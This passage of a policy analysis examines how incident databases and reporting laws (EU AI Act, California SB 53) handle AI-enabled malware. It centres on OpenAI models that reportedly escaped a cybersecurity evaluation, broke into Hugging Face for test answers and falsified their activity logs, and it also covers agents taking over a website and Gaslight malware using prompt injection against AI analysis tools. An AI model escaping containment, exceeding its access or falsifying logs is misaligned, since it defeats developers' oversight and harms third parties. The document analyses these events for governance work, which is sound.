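One answer is that nobody should expect a product law to govern criminals, just as people do not usually fault car safety rules for failing to stop criminals from using cars. The EU based most of the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, and the Act is enforced by market surveillance authorities, which also handle unsafe goods. They can order a company to correct a product or withdraw it from sale, but such an order would be useless against an anonymous ransomware group.

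This answer is convincing for LAMEHUG and for a criminal version of PromptLock, whose developers are already breaking more serious laws, but it is much weaker for agents that lawful organisations build or use. OpenAI could have followed a rule on monitoring its tests, and a company that runs OpenClaw could follow a rule on isolating its agents from the rest of the computer. In these cases the Act's authorities would be dealing with the kind of organisation that product law is designed for, and Csernatoni and Pawlak are right that such law contains little about how an agent behaves once it is running.

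They also propose clearer legal powers to cut hostile users off from models, cloud computing, hosting and payment services. These powers could stop malware like LAMEHUG but would do little against the worm that Guan and colleagues designed to run its model on captured machines.

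## What counts as an "AI incident" in public databases

An event can qualify as an AI incident in public databases if an AI system contributed to harm, even if the malware involved contains no AI. This test is looser than the EU AI Act's, whose rules for AI systems apply to malware only if the malware is itself an AI system.

The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects cases from the news. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, where human editors decide what to include.

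### The definitions

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
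- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard the same way as an AI incident, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, so near misses count as hazards. It also defines more severe categories, up to an "AI disaster", which are ranked by the harm done and not by what the AI did.

The definition of an incident easily covers malware. Perset and Aranda specify that "use" includes intentional misuse, and that harm to property includes financial and reputational damage to organisations. The definition also includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so the system can be several steps away from the victim.

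The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors can therefore add a case before anyone has proved that harm occurred or that AI caused it. The OECD's database classes a near harm as a hazard rather than an incident, so the two databases' incident totals are not comparable.

### How entries get in

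The OECD's monitor depends on language models at almost every stage, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups involve AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, removes groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

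The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, if GPT-4o first classifies an event as an incident but the models label two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as the type of harm. The OECD does not independently check the articles.

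The monitor keeps adding articles to an entry for four days. According to its methodology, later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. The methodology gives the number of cases found as about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

The AI Incident Database works more slowly. People submit reports, and editors review them and group those about the same event under a numbered incident. Outside organisations contribute the classification schemes and are responsible for them, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as its metadata, which includes these classifications.

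### Malware in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* lists PromptLock as a hazard. This is the right label, since the university's prototype harmed nobody. The classifier labeled three of the five listed articles hazards and two incidents. Its explanation for one of the incident labels was that the ransomware "directly leads to harm by encrypting or locking users' data". The program is designed to do that, but it had not done so to any real victim. If the classifier had made the same mistake with one of the other three articles, PromptLock would have been labeled an incident.

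The majority rule works less well when a news story covers several programs. The OECD's *AI-Powered Malware Enables Adaptive Cyberattacks*, an entry about Google's November 2025 report, is labeled an "incident" overall, but the classifier labeled at least six articles about the report as hazards. Both labels have some basis, because the report covered PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian hackers had used against Ukraine, and PROMPTFLUX, which probably never worked. The monitor combined them into one incident because it counts news stories rather than attacks.

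TuxBot, from July 2026, is malware that turns internet-connected devices into a botnet. It counts as an incident because its developer wrote it with a language model's help, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted TuxBot v3 IoT Botnet Actively Exploits Devices for DDoS Attacks*. This meets the definition because the developer's use of an AI system indirectly led to harm. The AI system here is the language model, not TuxBot itself.

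If the OECD applied this reasoning consistently, a large share of new malware would soon qualify. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 560 of which had used Claude to develop malware. Most such programs will never appear in the monitor, because it includes only cases where someone notices the AI's contribution and a journalist writes about it. A rise in entries like TuxBot could therefore reflect more AI-written malware or just more interest in finding it.

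Gaslight, malware for Apple computers that researchers linked to North Korea in June 2026, contains fake system messages intended to make AI analysis tools misread it or stop examining it. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* counts this as an incident on the grounds that a misled analysis tool has malfunctioned and so contributes to data theft. But it does not identify any case in which Gaslight misled a tool and a victim suffered as a result, so "hazard" would have been the safer label for the AI's part.

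TuxBot and Gaslight both count as AI incidents, although AI helped the attackers in one and was their target in the other. Neither program is known to use a model to make decisions while running.

### LAMEHUG and its seven "AI systems"

The AI Incident Database files LAMEHUG as incident 1220. The AI Incident Database's *LAMEHUG Malware Reportedly Integrates Large Language Model for Real-Time Command Generation* lists seven "implicated AI systems":

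- the Qwen model that wrote the commands
- Hugging Face's service, through which LAMEHUG reached the model
- LAMEHUG itself
- an AI image generator
- ordinary executable files made from Python code
- a file server that received stolen data
- a web address used for the same purpose

The server, the web address and the executables are not AI systems under any of the definitions discussed so far. They can help a security analyst look for the same attackers, but a researcher who included them in a count of AI systems involved in attacks would get an absurd result.

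The list of organisations has similar problems. It lists Fancy Bear and APT28 as two deployers, although they are the same group. It also gives Hugging Face and Alibaba as the alleged developers of the AI system. Alibaba developed the model, but Hugging Face only hosted it, and neither company wrote the malware. Anyone who ranked companies by how many incidents list them as developers would count this attack against both.

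Incident 950 concerns "AI-powered malware" that a Disney employee downloaded in 2024, after which hackers gained access to millions of internal messages. The AI Incident Database's *hugging face* page lists GitHub, Reddit, the messaging services Slack and Discord, a password manager and a driving game among the implicated systems. US prosecutors later described the program as malware posing as a tool for making AI art, which would mean that AI served only as bait.

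### Classifying the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in by OpenAI's models is incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database. The database's human editors handled it better than the OECD's automatic process in one important respect, by collecting the reports under a single number. By late November 2026 they had collected 12, published over more than two months. The entry, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, also has a dated chronology that the editors extended as new facts emerged.

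The list of implicated systems is again too long. Its eight items include the test the models were trying to pass and Hugging Face's servers, which were the target. OpenAI appears as developer, deployer and victim. More importantly, nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to the incident, so its structured data did not show whether a person had intended the attack or how independently the models had acted.

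The OECD has at least three entries that cover the same intrusion:

| Date of entry | What it covers | How it explains the label |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | The intrusion | A malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure |
| 28 July 2026 | The intrusion and four other platforms | "Malfunction or misuse" of an AI system it identifies as ChatGPT |
| 23 August 2026 | The intrusion, together with cases at Meta and Anthropic | AI systems acting beyond their intended limits and harming property |

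The OECD covers the Hugging Face attack in three entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The four-day limit probably explains the repetition, since each new disclosure brought more articles. The July summaries differ on whether the models took data, and the August summary wrongly suggests that Meta's and Anthropic's models also attacked Hugging Face.

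Counting entries would give three incidents here but only one for Google's report, which covers several malware programs. The errors do not cancel out, because a case that stays in the news longer is likely to generate more entries.

### Whether any field records what the AI decided

The taxonomy applied to LAMEHUG comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a categorized collection of AI risks. One field records whether the main cause of the harm was "AI", "human" or "other", and another records whether the outcome was intentional. LAMEHUG's cause is "human", its outcome is "intentional", and its category is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These values reasonably describe a spying operation, but they would be the same if LAMEHUG's model had planned the whole attack for the spies, so they don't show how little the model decided.

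Listing "AI" as the cause of an incident is also a poor measure of autonomy. Of the 988 classified incidents on the AI Incident Database's MIT page, 699 have AI as their main cause. The largest subcategory, with 253 incidents, covers systems that were not capable or reliable enough. A system can therefore count as the cause because it failed at its task, even if it made no plans. These classifications were generated by software.

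The Hugging Face intrusion would be awkward to classify under this scheme. The taxonomy defines an outcome as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. The models broke in to obtain the answers to their test, but nobody at OpenAI expected them to. The taxonomy also places cyberattacks under "Malicious Actors & Misuse", while a separate group covers AI that acts against its designers' goals. A researcher who searched only the first group for AI-enabled intrusions would find LAMEHUG and might miss the Hugging Face intrusion, which was much more autonomous.

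Two other schemes have a field for autonomy. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes one of them, the OECD's proposed form for reporting incidents. The form has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. Question 26, which is optional, covers the AI system's maximum level of autonomy on a four-step scale, from supporting a person to acting with no person involved. The monitor's entries on PromptLock and the Hugging Face intrusion do not show a level of autonomy. They show the AI's "task", which hints at the difference between the two cases without measuring it. The task is "content generation" for PromptLock and "goal-driven organisation" for OpenAI's models.

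The other scheme, one of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database, comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two people annotate each incident independently. At autonomy level 1 the system operates without anyone watching, at level 2 a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 the system makes suggestions and a person decides. The chart of economic sectors on the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page adds up to only about 270 incidents, while the database's incident numbers have passed 1,600. LAMEHUG and the Hugging Face intrusion have no CSET labels.

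Even complete data would not solve the problem, because CSET's levels measure human supervision. Applied to four of the cases in earlier sections, they would give roughly these results:

| Case | Likely CSET level | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | 1 | The wording of a few Windows commands |
| Adaptive worm (Toronto) | 1 | How to break into each machine |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 1 | Whom to attack, and how |
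| Espionage campaign | 2 or 3 | Most of the steps, with people approving the critical ones |

LAMEHUG would get the same level as OpenAI's agents because nobody supervised either as they ran. The espionage campaign would rate as less autonomous than LAMEHUG, although Claude made far more decisions in it. The OECD's four-step scale has the same weakness. To separate these cases, a database would need to record both whether anyone supervised the model and which decisions it made, such as the choice of target, method and next step.

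CERT/CC's *Autonomy*, a draft scale from a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, comes somewhat closer. It distinguishes agents that need human approval, agents that act alone within tight limits and agents that act freely on live systems. But it is designed for rating vulnerabilities, not describing past attacks.

### What security catalogues record

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, by contrast, is meant to help defenders recognise how attackers behave. It breaks attacks into techniques, such as stealing passwords, and links them to the groups and malware that have used them. Glexia's *LAMEHUG*, a copy of the ATT&CK entry with a security company's commentary, lists the program simply as malware and links it to APT28. Listing a program in ATT&CK does not require anyone to decide whether the AI caused the harm, so most disputes about what counts as an AI incident do not arise.

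A list of techniques can hide what was unusual about an attack. Guru and colleagues matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, and all 13,873 observations fitted an existing category. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, which was above the median of 16 but similar to dozens of groups that Anthropic considered medium-risk. Several low-risk groups used more than 30. The campaign was unusual because Claude linked the techniques together and chose when to change course, and ATT&CK had no category for that.

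Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. This is not independent evidence that autonomy makes attacks more dangerous, because Anthropic designed the score and it gives more points to tools that can automate actions. The narrower finding, that the number of techniques used does not show who directed them, does not depend on the score.

The analysis used a version of ATT&CK that MITRE has since updated. The current version, released in October 2026, adds AI-related techniques and an entry for a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). An earlier update introduced "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", as the security company SCYTHE notes. Categories like these make AI's involvement easier to search for, but they identify the task an attacker used AI for, not how much of the operation the AI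 directed.

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue that *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents as a response to attacks on AI systems. Gaslight would fit this purpose well. But ATLAS also covers attacks that use AI, and MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* gives LAMEHUG as an example of the technique it describes. The same label would fit the Toronto worm, whose model generated commands as part of a plan it had devised itself.

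ATLAS records whether a technique has been used in a real attack or only shown to work, a distinction that was difficult for the OECD's classifier. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has a "maturity" level: feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and realized if attackers have used it in a real incident. PromptLock alone would qualify a technique as feasible, while LAMEHUG would raise it to realized. A similar field in the incident databases would stop a frightening description of a prototype from looking like evidence of an attack.

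### What the data can support

Databases have good reason to include events broadly. A database that accepted only events with proven harm would leave out PromptLock and the Toronto worm, which give policymakers time to prepare for attacks that criminals have not yet carried out. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for the same reason. Requiring the malware itself to use AI would exclude TuxBot, and with it some evidence that AI helps people write malware.

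Because the definition is so broad, the totals mean very little. An "AI incident" can be a botnet that a model helped to write, a program designed to fool an AI tool, malware merely disguised as AI, or an agent that chose its own victim. These call for different responses, from better monitoring by AI companies to ordinary advice about suspicious downloads. Narrowing the definition would discard useful cases, so it would be better to record AI's role in each case and let users of the data select the ones they need. The OECD's proposed form already has a mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident, with answers such as "direct cause" and "contributing factor", but the monitor's malware entries do not show an answer.

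How much detail a database needs depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, along with who reports, which events count and what happens afterwards. The existing databases are good enough for finding cases to study, noticing a new kind of attack and checking whether a proposed rule would cover real events.

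In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases, most of which came from real events. The criteria called for immediate escalation of a state-sponsored espionage operation, but only an alert for an autonomous agent that had acted against its users' wishes. This kind of test needs accurate descriptions of individual cases, but it doesn't need a database that contains every attack or counts each one only once.

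The data cannot support claims about how fast autonomous attacks are increasing, which countries suffer most or which developer's models are most dangerous. It would also be a mistake to make policy depend on the totals, for example by tightening the rules if AI-enabled attacks doubled in a year. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks can monitor their losses for abnormal changes only because they agreed on categories of loss and report them consistently. AI incident databases do not yet have agreed categories and consistent reporting.

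## Which incidents developers must report by law

Banks report their losses in agreed categories largely because regulators require it, and governments have begun to require similar reporting from AI companies. In July 2025, only China and the EU had compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

The European and American laws require reports only from the company that developed the model or supplied the AI system, and only for events above a certain severity. An attack can therefore go unreported because it did too little damage or because no company with a duty to report was involved.

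### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

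This resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but the words "serious" and "irreversible" exclude much of what the OECD's monitor collects. A near miss, which the OECD would record as a hazard, is not a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about the lack of clarity.

Article 73, one of two articles that use the definition, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system intended to help authorities spot harmful patterns. The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so nobody will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The delay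 makes little difference to malware, which is hardly ever high-risk under the Act.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must keep records of serious incidents and possible remedies and report what it knows "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, although the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

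The Act does not define "undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it:

| Type of incident | First report due after the company learns its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
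| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category is the most relevant to hacking, and it has no counterpart in Article 3(49). A company could argue that a cyberattack must also cause one of the four harms in the Act before anyone has to report it.

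Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code does not require signatories to report near misses, but that they must consider them when identifying risks and may have to reassess their safety framework because of them. The Code also suggests searching known malware for signs of a model's use as one way to monitor the model after release.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

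California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
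2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does certain things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

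A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York sets a general deadline of 72 hours under a law that takes effect in January 2027. California's reports go to the state, not the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

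### The Hugging Face intrusion under California's law

The first three categories don't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the fourth category into three elements and finds each uncertain.

The first is deception. The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception has been stronger since 26 August, when METR's investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to call anything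 but deceiving whoever reads them.

The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this as excluding the intrusion, because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the wording better, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to find out how well the models could exploit software flaws. If any evaluation were enough, a developer would never have to report a model that deceived it during, for example, a chemistry test.

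Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. An intrusion with limited financial damage also falls far short of mass injury. Still, one can reasonably argue that the intrusion meets this element, because an incident can demonstrate a greater risk before the harm happens. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the intrusion did not show that models like these could do a billion dollars' worth of damage.

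California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's findings on the falsified logs came 16 days later, though they would not have settled the question of catastrophic risk. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

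The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure already contained more than that.

### The same intrusion under EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents.

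The intrusion clearly falls under the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the Code. It is harder to fit under the Act's own list of harms. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, it recovered, so any disruption was not irreversible. The intrusion may have caused serious harm to property, depending on how much the clean-up cost and whether such costs count. The strongest argument that it qualifies may concern fundamental rights, because the models read records of users' searches. If those records contained personal data, the intrusion may have involved a breach of EU data protection law, although nobody has established that it did.

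A more basic objection is that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considered it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in that market. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

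Scannell's reading fits the Act's literal wording better, at least for the unreleased model. The recitals give the Commission some support because, under them, providers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. Scannell's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named. If that model was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion for testing before a model is on the market would not obviously apply, although OpenAI was using a version that was less likely to refuse. An intrusion by unreleased models alone, against a company without European customers, would be much harder to bring under the Act.

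### What OpenAI did not report

Independent security researchers said in September that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

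OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Hennis, writing ten days before Euractiv's article, believed this was the incident OpenAI had reported. Euractiv is more reliable on this point because it distinguished the two cases and had asked the Commission. Hennis's legal argument is still useful. He found it difficult to fit the website incident into Article 3(49), since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages hardly counts as serious harm to property.

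Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, because the Hugging Face intrusion appears to be the worst of its known incidents. That reading is defensible on the published facts, since there was no serious harm to report if the RubyGems agents only retrieved public information. But OpenAI is the first to decide whether an incident is serious, and regulators learned of the dispute only because outsiders had investigated.

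The AI Office has since used another of its powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The AI Office has not found that either company broke the law.

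Such requests may be more useful than the reporting duty, since the AI Office can ask for details that a company would leave out of a report. But they only help once the office knows there is something to ask about.

### Ransomware and worms

Both legal regimes were designed around developers of very capable models, so they deal with the Hugging Face intrusion better than with most malware. Suppose a criminal group adapts a program like PromptLock and attacks a hospital in Germany, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. The table compares this case with one in which someone releases a version of the Toronto worm on the open internet.

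| Event | Who must report under Article 55? | Who must report under the US state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware that uses a leading commercial model | The model's developer, once it knows | Probably nobody, unless the harm is catastrophic |
| The same ransomware with a small open-weight model | Nobody | Nobody |
| A worm running on a small open-weight model | Nobody | Nobody |

In the first case, the ransomware and the remote model together form an AI system that has indirectly led to a death. The model's developer should therefore report to the AI Office, within ten days if it has signed the Code. But the developer first has to learn that its model was involved. The ransomware's requests to the model may look like ordinary programming, and the hospital's investigators have no duty to tell the developer what they found on the machine.

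The American result depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. A model that follows a criminal's instructions is under the criminal's control, though not its developer's, so the third category probably doesn't apply even though a patient has died. The second category would apply only if a single incident passed the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An attack on a single hospital would be very unlikely to pass it, though WannaCry might have, as some estimates of its worldwide damage run to several billion dollars.

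With a small open-weight model, the developer's duties disappear. PromptLock's designers used OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI has said that training the larger one took about 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a tenth of the American one. The figure is rough, since chips can run faster at lower precision but spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI is a frontier developer because of its other models, but the reporting duties concern incidents with models that meet the thresholds, so it would have nothing to report about this one unless the Commission had designated the model as a systemic risk.

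Even if the worm did $10 billion of damage, no developer would have to report it under the state laws, because the model driving it would not be a frontier model. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but does not require it. The Code's five-day category mentions models that copy out their own parameters, which resembles the replication experiments with Qwen. The category doesn't apply to them, because the model is too small and anyone can already download its parameters.

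Classifying a model as a systemic risk after an attack would not help much either. Alibaba, for example, could be required to report what it knew about a worm that used one of its Qwen models, but it would have no record of requests sent to copies running on other people's machines. Alibaba might also have duties in China.

The victims are a better source of information. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations must warn national authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. The German hospital would have to do this whichever model the attackers used. But the directive does not require victims to say whether AI was involved, and the report goes to a cybersecurity authority, not the AI Office. Officials could therefore know about every infected hospital without realising that a language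 model had planned the attacks.

### Proposals for broader duties

Arnold and Llerena argue that the American laws require developers to judge incidents too early. Before deciding whether to report, a developer must determine whether the model deceived it or revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, but this often becomes clear only after an investigation. METR, for example, described the falsified logs more than a month after OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion.

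One proposal would require developers to report events that are likely to change what governments or the public believe about AI risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Because existing reports are so short, the proposal's supporters think developers could report a much wider range of events with little extra work, while more demanding reports could be reserved for the worst cases.

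They also want governments to know more about the models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. SB 53 already covers unreleased models, because its definition of a frontier model depends on training, not release. The difficulty in the Hugging Face case was the threshold for what counts as an incident.

In August, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change, which would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. OpenAI had opposed the state's first AI safety bill and did not support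 SB 53 until after the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet OpenAI's test, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The takeover of the German website probably would not meet it, unless the agents had access to something confidential. Whether the RubyGems case met it would depend on what the agents tried to do. The proposal would not apply to criminals who use a released model, so the law would still not cover the ransomware or the worm.

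Its monitoring requirement may be as important as the lower threshold. Anthropic, for example, discovered its three incidents only when it reviewed old test runs. A company that must report any incidents it finds, but isn't required to look for them, has a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly.

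Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. The bill listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable event. But it too required the event to increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting under SB 1047 as under SB 53. Wiener's point about audits is stronger, since SB 1047 would have required independent ones, while METR and Redwood Research could examine the intrusion only on OpenAI's terms.

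### The case for narrow duties

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is a fair objection to the broadest proposals. Models often behave unexpectedly in tests, and one purpose of testing is to find such behaviour. If developers had to report every case, an office receiving the reports would struggle to identify the important ones, and developers might test less to avoid the paperwork.

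The objection is much weaker against a duty to report only unauthorised access to someone else's systems. In Anthropic's review of its own tests, only about one run in 23,500 involved such access. Even if other developers' models did this several times as often, a small office could read all the reports.

Deadlines are another concern, because the people who would have to write a report may also be trying to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest that companies send a simple notice first and the details after they have dealt with the incident. For less urgent events, they would allow periodic reports that combine and anonymise several cases. They also want clear confidentiality rules, so that companies need not worry about exposing trade secrets.

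Some opponents of SB 1047 object to state legislation more than to reporting. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill, because he thought the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. His argument has some merit because a state emergency office has little expertise in assessing an unreleased model. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so for now the practical alternative to a state reporting requirement is voluntary disclosure.

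### Where the law stands in December 2026

OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time, The Next Web reported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears to be unchanged. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that state lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at a hearing in late October and were still calling for broader legislation. The new session opens on 7 December.

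SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department could propose a lower compute threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois use the same definition of "frontier model", which gives that argument some support.

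In the EU, what developers must report depends for now on how the AI Office interprets the existing Act. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. If the Commission keeps to the position its official described, developers will have to report any escape that affects the EU market, unless a court disagrees. That would settle much of the argument about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not require anyone to report a criminal running a small model on captured machines.

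## What the AI companies' own risk frameworks measure

The AI companies' risk frameworks are meant to catch dangerous abilities before a model's release, whereas reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. The frameworks measure what a company's own model can do, and their cyber thresholds do not cover finished malware. An attacker can build working malware around a model that falls well short of those thresholds.

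### The cyber thresholds

OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), requires strong safeguards before release for a model at the High threshold, and even during development for a model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still applying the framework's cyber thresholds in September 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber level. Google measures the harm a model adds against what attackers could do without generative AI.

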